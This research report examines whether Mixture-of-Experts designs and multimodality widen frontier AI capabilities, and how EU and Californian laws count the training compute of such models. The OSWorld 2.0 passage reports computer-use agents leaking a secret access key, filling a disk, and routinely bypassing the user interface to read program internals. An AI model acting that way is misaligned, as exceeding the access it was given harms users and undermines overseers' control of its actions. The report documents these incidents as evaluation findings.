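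An expert inside an MoE layer is a small component that seldom specialises in an academic subject, if it specialises at all. When Mistral's researchers examined Mixtral, their 2023 MoE model, they found no clear division of experts by topic, but they did find patterns that looked more like syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than whole fields.

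Vocabulary accounts for some of the apparent specialisation by topic. Medical and legal texts use different words, so a router that responded only to words would still send them to different experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tests this by comparing which neurons, the small units inside experts, a model selects for texts from different domains. In OLMoE, an open research model, the selections for different domains overlapped by 24%. The overlap doubled to 48% when the comparison included only tokens found in all 18 groups of text. Shared words therefore explain much of the shared processing, but the same word still selects partly different neurons in different contexts. The paper also finds neurons for different domains inside the same expert, so even real specialisation in a topic need not be confined to one expert.

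Specialisation by language is clearer, although it varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how much weight routers give each expert on Hebrew and English text. In a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, 56% of experts favoured one of the languages, compared with about a quarter in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. These figures average the weights for each expert number across all layers. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next, so averaging can hide specialists that exist in only some layers.

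A router may favour an expert without the model depending on it, so Salomone and colleagues tested dependence in Command A+ by switching experts off. They picked the 16 experts that the model used most distinctively for each of mathematics, code, general questions, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Before the test, they published their prediction that each group would matter mainly for its own subject or language. They then blocked one group at a time, forcing the router to use other experts, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each kind of text. They counted a group as a module if blocking it harmed prediction in its own subject or language more than blocking 16 random experts did, and if the harm to any other subject or language was at most a third as large.

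Only the Arabic group clearly passed. With it blocked, the model's uncertainty about the next token in Arabic text rose from the equivalent of 8 equally likely options to 49, while its English predictions worsened much less. The Spanish group looked like a module on one collection of texts, but on another, blocking it also harmed Arabic. Blocking the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a general test. Blocking the code group had no visible effect on 60 programming problems, although the model became worse at predicting text about code. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily recognise. Mathematics, code and general reasoning seem to share much of their processing.

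The study covers only one model in depth, its accuracy tests were small, and Spanish and mathematics would also have passed under a looser statistical rule. The same method did find the separate groups for languages and tasks that earlier researchers had reported in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it can detect modules where they exist. The result is evidence against the idea that a developer could remove a hazardous field from a model by deleting the experts for that field. Salomone and colleagues did not test hazardous subjects, but if even mathematics has no experts of its own, there is little reason to expect that virology does.

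### The claim that MoE widens what models can do

If experts do not specialize in subjects, the claim that MoE gives a model wider abilities needs another justification. Lawmakers have not made that claim. The definitions of a frontier model in the EU and the three American states do not mention experts, and Annex XIII of the EU AI Act does not list network design among its criteria.

The section on how capabilities have developed in the World Internet Conference's report on frontier AI doesn't mention MoE either. It attributes much of the progress on complex problems to post-training and inference compute, and adds that models can now combine several kinds of data. It credits tools, cooperation between agents and control of robots for the shift from producing text to carrying out tasks.

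Technical papers come closer to making the claim, but they word it loosely. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* explains the move to MoE by saying that the design makes it "tractable to grow models large enough to serve heterogeneous signals", which is a point about cost. Tian and colleagues suggest that experts "seem to enable higher performance ceilings in key areas", but they base this on one comparison between two models with almost the same average score.

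The argument is that MoE should lead to new abilities because larger models have often turned out to have them, and MoE makes larger models practical. This conflates three claims that need different evidence: that MoE gives more capacity for the same number of operations, that it lets a model store more knowledge, and that it creates new kinds of ability.

### More capacity for the same computation

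The claim about capacity is well supported. In the Apple study *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained MoE models that varied in size and in sparsity, the share of experts left idle. A layer that uses K of its E experts has a sparsity of S = (E − K)/E, which is about 94% for Command A+. At every training budget they tried, the sparser models reached a lower loss, as long as the total number of parameters was free to grow.

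As a model becomes sparser, the best total number of parameters rises, which gives the model more capacity to fit the data. The best number of active parameters falls, which reduces the compute needed for each token, so the developer can train on more text with the same compute. For example, halving the active parameters allows training on twice as many tokens.

Abnar and colleagues extend the usual scaling law to include sparsity:

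L(N, D, S) = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e.

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1 − S is roughly the share of parameters that are active. The first two terms and the constant e are the same as for a dense model. The other two terms represent the effect of sparsity, which in the last term depends on the model's size. To check the formula, the researchers fitted it without any of the models with 98% sparsity and then used it to predict those models' loss.

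The result changes when memory is limited. With a fixed total number of parameters, there is a best level of sparsity. A small model that is sparser than that performs worse because it uses too few parameters on each token. A company with plenty of memory can therefore gain more from MoE than someone with a single chip.

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to measure how much training compute the MoE design saves. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a certain loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs. Leverage increased as the compute budget grew and as the share of active experts fell, down to the lowest share they tested, 0.8%. From these patterns they predicted that a model with about 3% of its experts active would have a leverage of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP.

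They tested the prediction with an MoE model that had 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for the MoE model and about 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense model. The dense model improved faster at first, but by the end their losses differed by only about 0.01. The MoE model needed almost three times as much memory because it had almost three times as many total parameters.

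At the illustrative scaling-law rate used earlier, a sevenfold gain reduces the loss above the floor by about 25%, which is a large improvement for a change in design.

Researchers once disagreed about whether the gain from MoE lasts as models grow. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it fades beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this finding to the study's fixed amount of training data. They argue that MoE models do best with more tokens and fewer active parameters than dense models, so the fixed amount left them undertrained. Abnar and colleagues found that the gain did not fade at any of the compute budgets they tested. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reproduces the main result of Abnar and colleagues in new runs, where greater sparsity lowered the loss at all five compute budgets.

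All these comparisons count only operations, so the best model by that measure may not be the best one for a real cluster of chips, where memory and the traffic between chips also add time and expense. The experiments are also small. Even the dense model's run in the Ling team's comparison used about 270 times less compute than the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers of much larger models have kept paying to train MoE models, which suggests that a good part of the gain remains at larger scale but doesn't show that the factor is still seven.

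### More stored knowledge

An MoE model's extra parameters are most useful for remembering facts. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on invented phone books with between 100,000 and 3 million entries, and recorded the largest book from which a model could recall at least 90% of the requested numbers. This capacity depended on the total number of parameters, however few were active. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters remembered more than a dense model with ten times as many.

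Their mathematical analysis shows why this is possible. A dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of random examples it has to memorise, and it uses all of them every time. A router can divide the examples among the experts, so each expert has to memorise only its share. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, a dense model would need about a million parameters to memorise a million examples. If each token is represented by a list of 100 numbers, an MoE model with 100 experts would need about as many parameters in total, but only about 10,000 would be active.

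Extra experts helped much less on a task that required reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues gave models lists of the connections in 50-point networks that the models had not seen, and asked for the shortest route between two points. Adding experts did not consistently improve the results, but wider models, which represent each token with a longer list of numbers, did better.

For a related problem, Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer model below a certain width fails however many experts it has. Attention must compress the information it collects from other tokens into a single list of numbers before passing it to the experts, and no expert can recover information that didn't fit. The proof covers only a single layer that answers at once. A real model has dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the proof does not limit what a large MoE model can work out.

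Larger experiments showed a similar pattern. Jelassi and colleagues trained dense and MoE models on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. The MoE models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on factual questions, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. The larger MoE models also had a wider gap in performance between math problems they had seen in training and new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memory.

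Comparing an MoE model with a dense model that has the same total number of parameters puts the MoE model at a disadvantage, because the dense model uses far more computation per token. Jelassi and colleagues also compared MoE and dense models with equal loss on general and mathematical text, and found that the MoE models were better at recalling facts and about equal at reasoning. The paper's subtitle, "Experts improve memorization more than reasoning", is therefore accurate, but it doesn't mean that MoE models reason worse than dense models trained with the same amount of compute.

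Abnar and colleagues, however, found that among models with equal loss, sparsity made no difference to factual knowledge, common sense or language understanding. The denser models were better at reading comprehension, where the answer is in a text the model has just received. They suggest that the sparser models may do too little computation per token for this. Letting a model write out its reasoning adds computation, and it helped their MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The two studies disagree about whether MoE models know more than dense models with the same loss, but the evidence that extra experts add knowledge for a given amount of computation per token is strong.

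The Ling team's two models show how uneven the differences can be. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | What it mainly tests | Dense, 6.1 billion | MoE, 0.85 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 24.8 | 27.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| Multi-LogiEval | Logical reasoning | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 48.0 | 35.7 |
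| GSM8K | School mathematics | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| Average of all the tests | | 44.0 | 45.5 |

The MoE model was much worse on one set of reasoning tasks and better on another, so these results don't show a clear split between memory and reasoning. The comparison used one model of each kind, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Tian and colleagues highlight a 16-point lead on a programming test, HumanEval-Plus, where the MoE model scored 51.8. But it scored 35.4 on the original HumanEval, which has the same problems and less thorough checks. A model should not do better on the stricter version, so something besides programming ability probably affected the scores.

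Better recall could add most to hazardous capabilities where an attacker lacks information scattered over many specialist texts. It would matter less for long searches for software flaws like those in OpenAI's tests of Astra. This is an inference from tests of ordinary knowledge, since none of these studies measured hazardous knowledge.

### New kinds of ability

None of this shows that MoE creates new kinds of ability. In the Ling team's comparison, a dense model using seven times as much compute reached nearly the same loss and average score as the MoE model, and each model did better on some individual tests. Abnar and colleagues write that their results may mean sparsity brings no benefit beyond more efficient pretraining. They also warn that this may only reflect the small scale of their experiments, so sparsity could still have an effect that appears only in very large models.

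MoE can still bring a new ability within reach indirectly, by lowering the cost of training. Suppose models start to find serious software flaws at a performance level that a dense model needs 7 × 10^25 FLOP to reach. With a leverage of seven, a developer could reach that level with 10^25 FLOP, sooner and for much less money. More companies could then afford such a model, although each would still need enough memory for all its experts. This effect isn't specific to MoE, since a better algorithm or cleaner data would lower the cost in the same way.

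Little can be inferred from the indirect effect about the breadth of a model's capabilities. A general fall in loss may improve a model in many fields at once, but which fields improve depends on its training data and on what its developers reward in post-training. Adding experts does not give a model image data, a web browser or training in breaking into networks.

A direct test would run the full set of hazardous-capability evaluations on a dense model and an MoE model with the same data, post-training and loss. If the MoE model consistently passed thresholds in more domains across repeated runs, that would be evidence that the design itself widens what models can do. The scaling studies used only ordinary benchmarks, and the companies that run hazardous-capability tests have not published such a comparison.

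## How multimodal models work and what they add

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one modality, such as text and images. A new modality can give a model an ability that extra experts cannot. For example, a text-only model can't read a photograph of a failed experiment. Multimodality therefore more plausibly widens what models can do than MoE does. But the abilities that most worry regulators (breaking into software and speeding up AI research) depend mainly on text and code, and images and sound explain little of their growth.

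### How images and sound become tokens

The simplest way to turn a picture into tokens is to cut it into square patches. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels and used patches of 14 by 14. That gives 16 patches along each side, or 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. One layer of multiplications converts these into a list as long as the one that represents a text token, so the rest of the network can process both kinds of token.

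Doubling the width and height of the image gives 1,024 tokens, about as many as these models could process at once. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would need about 10,500. Developers often shrink images or merge neighbouring patches to save computation, but this can erase small print and fine details.

Another method converts an image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as is done with text. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* uses a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens for images and one of about 4,000 for sound. Its audio tokenizer produces 40 tokens per second, so a minute of speech takes 2,400 tokens. A transcript of that minute might take only about 200 text tokens, but it would leave out the speaker's voice, tone and timing.

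Video is a series of images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept one frame per second of their training videos, so anything that happens between two frames is lost. At 256 tokens per frame, a minute of video takes 15,360 tokens.

### Separate encoders and single networks

In late fusion, an image passes through an encoder, a separate network for processing images. A small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can process alongside text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) notes that most models for images and text still use this design. It lets a developer reuse an existing language model and encoder. However, the two parts have learned from different data and for different purposes, which limits how closely the model can combine images and text. The encoder also usually processes the image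 without the user's question, so its output is the same whatever the question is.

In early fusion, a single network processes image patches and text together from its first layer, with almost no parameters reserved for one modality. Researchers call a multimodal model native if developers train it from scratch on all its modalities, which they can do with either early or late fusion. Shukor and colleagues compared early and late fusion in native models, so their study does not directly compare early fusion with the common practice of adding an encoder to an already trained language model.

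### How models produce images, speech and actions

Many multimodal models, including those of Shukor and colleagues, take in images but output only text. To produce an image, a model needs a way to turn its output into pixels. A model with a fixed vocabulary of image tokens can predict them one at a time, as it does with text, and a decoder then converts the sequence into an image.

Tong and colleagues' models predict text in the usual way but make images by removing noise. During training, the software mixes the numbers that represent an image with random noise, and the model learns to predict the difference between the two. Suppose one of these numbers is 10 and its noise value is 2. A quarter of the way from noise to image, the mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. The correct prediction is 10 − 2 = 8, and adding three quarters of that to the mixture gives 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 10. To make a new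 image, the model starts from pure noise and, because its predictions are imperfect, makes 25 small corrections rather than one large one. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

A model can represent speech, like images, as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a decoder turns the audio tokens into a sound wave. An older method uses three programs in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. Each step adds delay, and the transcript loses the user's tone. Afridi and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-4o as a single model trained on text, images and audio that replies to speech almost as quickly as a person would.

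A multimodal agent may take in images but produce only text, because text can often express actions. Tong and colleagues write movements as text tokens, and many agents that operate a computer write short programs that move the mouse or press keys.

### Early fusion, late fusion and MoE compared

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters. The training data in the main experiments was 45% captioned images, 45% documents that mixed images and text, and 10% text alone. Early and late fusion reached about the same loss with the same compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the average loss by about 11%, close to the rate that researchers had found for text models. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory. For a given amount of compute, late fusion worked best with more parameters and early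 fusion with more training data.

They also compared training from scratch with starting from a text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and documents that mix text and images. A company that already has a good language model therefore saves a lot of training by adding images to it.

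MoE helped multimodal models too. MoE models that used one of eight experts for each token had a lower loss than dense models with the same number of active parameters. This advantage shrank as the models grew. After fine-tuning, a small MoE model answered 48.2% of questions about images correctly on average, compared with 47.6% for a dense early-fusion model and 46.8% for a late-fusion model. These differences are too small to show that MoE adds an ability.

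The experts specialised by modality, although experts seldom specialise by academic subject. Some processed mostly image tokens and others mostly text, especially in the first and last layers. A router that learned where to send tokens did better than a fixed rule that sent images to one expert and text to another.

Shukor and colleagues tested only one MoE arrangement and judged models mainly by their loss. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, near the top of their range, takes about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. They say it is still unclear whether their scaling laws hold for extremely large models.

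### Whether modalities help or compete with each other

The evidence that images make a model better at language is mixed, and the effects are mostly small. Larger effects would mean that multimodality could widen a model's abilities well beyond vision.

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* reports 268 training runs of MoE models on text, images and sound. Text and images interfered with each other, and images strongly interfered with learning from sound. Sound had almost no effect on the other two. The study expresses this as a change in how much a modality's data are worth:

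D_eff = D × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂).

D is the number of tokens from the modality in question, assuming none are repeated. The h terms are the shares of the other two modalities in the training data, and the v terms measure how much each one helps or interferes. For example, if images make up 20% of the data and their v for text is −0.5, each text token is worth e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of what it otherwise would be. A similar term covers competition for the model's parameters.

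Adding images and sound late in training can do more harm. In one run, the researchers continued training a text-only model on 10 billion tokens of text, 20 billion of images and 20 billion of sound. Its text loss rose sharply and did not settle. This did not happen when they used 40 billion tokens of text and 5 billion each of images and sound. Developers also can't make up for a shortage of images or recordings by repeating them, since more than about two passes over the same data brought almost no benefit.

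Tong and colleagues found less conflict. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding video slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text, while adding images with captions made them slightly worse. The captions' wording, which differs from that of web pages, seems to be the cause. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every model trained on a mixture did somewhat worse than the text-only model.

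The effect of images on text prediction also depends on how complex the images are. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), half of each model's training tokens were text and half were visual. Models that learned to produce plain backgrounds predicted text better than a model trained without images. Their perplexity was about 0.2 lower, where perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain about the next token. Even random noise helped. As the images became more complex, competition for the model's capacity outweighed this benefit.

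The studies represent images differently, and some add visual data to the text while others replace text with it, so their results are not directly comparable. None found that images make a model dramatically better at text, so a multimodal model's skill with code is unlikely to come mainly from images.

### Why policy documents connect multimodality with wider capability

The World Internet Conference's report on frontier AI warns that stronger multimodal capabilities "lower barriers to illegal and criminal activities". Its example is synthetic speech, which criminals have used to pose as technical support staff and persuade people to pay fees or install harmful software. The argument is that criminals can use a system that speaks for more kinds of fraud than one that only writes.

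The report also states that "the range of tasks these systems can perform continues to widen". Here, "these systems" are combinations of models, tools and environments, which would include a text model with access to a database. The sentence therefore does not attribute the widening to multimodality.

In their academic review of OpenAI's models, Afridi and colleagues write that "both the utility and risk profiles expand" with GPT-4o. They list concerns from OpenAI's safety report, including voice cloning, identifying speakers and persuasion. This is good evidence that a new modality brings new risks to test for, but it doesn't show how serious they are.

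### Modality as a legal criterion

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists a model's input and output modalities among the criteria for deciding whether it poses systemic risk. It gives text-to-text, text-to-image and multimodal models as examples, and refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality and to specific inputs and outputs such as biological sequences. The European Commission must therefore consider modality when it designates a model, but the annex doesn't say how much weight to give an extra modality.

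Modality also helps determine which models count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or generate images or video from text. The Commission reasons that a model with such flexible output can usually perform many tasks. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that just transcribes speech can meet it and still be too narrow to count.

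This compute figure is a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and the output test applies only to the lower category. A model that controlled a robot would meet the output test if it also answered questions in words, but not if it produced only robot movements.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to list the output modalities of each new frontier model in its transparency report. The list doesn't affect whether the law covers the model. It also leaves out inputs, so the developer of a model that reads laboratory photographs and replies in writing could truthfully list only text. For biological risk, the ability to take in images may matter more than the ability to produce them.

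### Four added abilities and their hazards

#### Reading laboratory images

Biologists often judge an experiment by how cells look under a microscope or by the pattern of bands on a gel. A text-only model can help only if the user describes what they see, and a novice may not know which details matter. A model that takes images could work from a photograph, which might help someone correct a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus.

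SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* presents the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures such troubleshooting. In 2025 it had 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. Each question describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight experts, with an average of almost six years of research experience, contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. It also left out some material it considered too dangerous.

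Virologists averaged 22.1% on question sets matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 55.8%, according to OpenAI.

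Individual experts scored low on the test, and lower than SecureBio had expected. Each correct answer is one that a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts often did not match it. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain the combined knowledge of many specialists. It also found a few cases in which the models consistently disagreed with the official answers, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the test. A high score shows that a model gives good advice on standard methods, many of them harmless, but does not directly measure how dangerous the model is.

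SecureBio's announcement doesn't give separate scores for questions with and without images, so the results don't show how much of the models' lead comes from interpreting images. If every image question required its image, a text-only model could reliably answer at most 101 of the 322 questions, or 31%. Researchers therefore test such models on the text questions alone. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which cannot process images, and gave the other models it compared the same 101 questions.

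Text-only questions are hard for people too. The July 2026 version of the test has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says experts scored 21.1% on those 107, close to the 22.1% on the full original test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model built for writing code roughly matched the expert baseline on the text questions. Much of the skill the test measures therefore doesn't require vision.

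Models also still misread scientific images. For one question in *VIALS* (2026), a test that uses life-science images, models had to identify which panels of a tissue picture show clearly defined blood vessels. Two panels do, but five of nine models named only one of them. An attacker who relied on such a reading might draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment without noticing.

#### Operating a computer from screenshots

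Some software has no convenient interface for other programs, so an agent has to look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. An agent that can do this can use bank websites, office programs and laboratory software. A criminal could have an agent fill in thousands of false claims, or use stolen passwords on websites designed for people.

The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test agents on long tasks of this kind. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent claims travel expenses by reading a guide, comparing receipts with bank records and reacting to an email that arrives while it works. The test also includes a simulated user whom the agent can ask for missing information.

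Software checks the final result of each task against an average of 27 criteria. The full-completion score counts only tasks that earn full credit, while the partial score averages the credit from all tasks. For four tasks with scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, full completion is 25% and the partial score is 60%. The table gives the results for agents limited to 500 steps, with several actions allowed per step.

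| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Full completion is the better measure for a user who needs a correct expense claim, but partial success may be enough to cause some kinds of harm. An agent that copies private files and then fails to send a report has already done damage.

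No model in the comparison of success by task length fully completed any of the tasks that take people more than 163 minutes. The agents could usually click buttons and write code, but they forgot instructions, missed new messages and did not check their work. They also had trouble with moving objects. In one task, a pop-up window moved between the screenshot and the click, so the agent clicked where the close button had been. These results date from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

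Later scores are harder to compare with earlier ones because the test has changed. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses the 8 August version and reports results for only the 82 tasks that run offline. Its percentages therefore don't show progress over the June results, which cover all 108 tasks.

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* also caused harm by accident. One published a project with a secret access key in its files, and another filled the computer's disk with audio files after noticing that little space was left. In about a third of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the user interface, for example by using browser functions to read a program's internal data. They did this through code, so removing their screenshots might not have prevented it.

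#### Speaking in real time

A model's ability to speak fluently adds most to the hazards of fraud and manipulation. A caller can answer objections, respond to hesitation and press a victim to act before they check the story. One system could make many such calls at once.

Criminals already use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials. The World Internet Conference's report cites the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which has documented such messages since April 2025. The senders try to win the target's trust and then gain access to accounts, information or money. A text model can write the script and a separate program can read it in a cloned voice, so these messages do not require a model that converses in real time. Real-time speech adds the ability to carry on a conversation.

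The state laws on frontier models offer little protection here because their definitions of catastrophic risk leave out manipulation and may not cover fraud spread across many victims.

#### Controlling robots

A model that controls a robot, vehicle or industrial machine can injure people directly, through error or misuse. A capable laboratory robot could also reduce the practical skill an attacker needs to make a biological weapon.

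Tong and colleagues tested one ability that such control would need. Their model received images of a place and a movement written as text, and predicted what a camera would show after the movement. A robot could use these predictions to compare movements before making one. The ability came mainly from general training on video and other data, and less from recordings of navigation. A developer could therefore give a model some of this ability without intending to build a robot.

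Predicting a view is much easier than handling laboratory equipment, which requires precise movement and a sense of touch. The World Internet Conference says the use of robots built on frontier models is spreading from controlled settings into the wider world. The state definitions of catastrophic risk could cover an unsupervised robot that attacked people, but only if the harm reached their high thresholds.

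### How much of the widening multimodality explains

One way to measure what multimodality adds is to ask in which domains a model would stop being hazardous if it could process only text. It would almost certainly remain hazardous in cyberattack. Astra worked from source code when it attacked a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's tests. Vision could help an attacker use a website or a graphical program, but Astra reached the Critical level mostly by reading and writing code and running commands.

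AI research also relies mainly on text and code. A model that reads charts might notice a failed training run sooner, but the same measurements are usually available as numbers. OpenAI's test of whether a model can find the causes of real research errors depends much more on following code and experimental records than on interpreting pictures. Despite being multimodal, Astra remained below OpenAI's High level in this domain.

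The answer is less certain for biology. Astra passed three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The other three tests consist of written questions, and Astra passed two of them, although one of those passes depends on counting refusals as correct answers. Images seem to deepen a model's ability in biology, because they let it help with problems that a user can't describe, but they are probably not why biology is on the list of hazardous domains.

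Multimodality explains more of the widening in hazardous capabilities if the list includes manipulation, fraud and physical harm. Even for these harms, a text model can write the persuasive script or the robot's plan, while a voice or robotic arm determines how the script or plan is carried out. The World Internet Conference's broad definition, which includes tools and robots, captures this widening better than a compute threshold does.

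*OSWorld 2.0* gives a rough idea of how much agents depend on vision. All the models received screenshots, but GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on these methods and roughly 37% on the visible interface. It also fully completed more tasks, so working through the screen may have helped, although the two models differ in many other ways.

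A better test would run one model through the same hazardous-capability evaluations with and without image and sound inputs. For tasks that can be put into words, the text version should include an expert's description of each image, to separate the ability to see a detail from the knowledge of what it means. Removing an input would not remove what the model learned from images during training, so researchers would also need a second model trained on the same text without the images. The training studies come close to this design, but they measured loss and ordinary tasks in models far smaller than the ones regulators worry about.

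## Counting the training compute of Mixture-of-Experts and multimodal models

Legal thresholds apply to the number of operations used to train a model, so the experts that an MoE model leaves idle for a token add nothing to the total. Training DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model from December 2024, took about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, while a dense model of the same size would have far exceeded it. For multimodal models, the main difficulty is deciding which separately trained parts to include in the total. The European Commission's guidance on this is fairly detailed, but California's law leaves most of these questions open.

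### The 6ND rule with active parameters

For an MoE model, N in the formula C ≈ 6ND is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek (2024) gives V3's size as 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and its pretraining data as 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need, on the same data,

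6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The dense model would be above the EU threshold of 10^25 and V3 is below it. Both are under the American threshold of 10^26.

This comparison exaggerates how much compute MoE saves, because the dense model would apply 18 times as much computation to each token and would probably be more capable. A fairer comparison is between V3 and a dense model with the same loss. If MoE reduces training compute by a factor of seven, as the Ling team found in much smaller models, that dense model would take about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It would exceed the EU threshold if MoE reduced compute by more than a factor of about three.

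Some newer models have more active parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion, so each training token takes 2.94 × 10^11 operations. Training would reach 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 340 trillion. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates of the compute actually used to train Mistral Large 4 or any other model. A dense model with as many total parameters as Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion, would reach the two thresholds after about 1.6 trillion and 16 trillion tokens.

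Developers already train models on around 34 trillion tokens. The European Commission's guidelines include worked examples of two small language models trained on 36 trillion tokens each. 340 trillion tokens would be more than nine times that amount. Text counts each time the model processes it, so the Commission treats 61 billion tokens used 164 times as about 10 trillion.

### Counting from the architecture

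The Commission lets developers choose between two methods. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the network during training by the number of operations in each full pass, forward and backward. The 6ND rule is a shortcut for this calculation. The Commission gives it only for some large dense language models, and its version uses the total number of parameters. A developer who applied that formula to V3 would report 18 times the actual compute. The full architecture-based calculation gives the right answer because idle experts perform no operations.

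Even with the correct N, the shortcut is less accurate for MoE models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts the training operations per token for several models on texts of 4,096 tokens. The table compares these counts with six times the number of active parameters, both in billions of operations.

| Model | Active parameters | 6N | Fuller count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
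| DeepSeek-V2 (MoE) | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen 72B (dense) | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

The gaps are probably larger for the MoE models because the shortcut leaves out most of the computation in attention, which makes up a larger share of the total in these models. Leaving experts idle reduces computation in the feed-forward layers but not in attention. Longer texts would widen the gap. DeepSeek later trained V3 to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but that stage took only about 4% of the chip-hours.

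The fuller count gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 using its own formulas. V3 is far below the EU threshold on any of these estimates, so the differences don't matter for it. But an MoE model that the shortcut puts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be slightly over the threshold if the fuller count added 13%.

### Counting from hardware use

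The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization.

Time is in seconds, peak speed is in FLOP per second, and utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. One of the Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. This method is useful for unusual models because it doesn't require a formula for the network's design.

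The largest source of error is usually utilization. DeepSeek trained V3 for 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed and the Commission's 50%, this gives

(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

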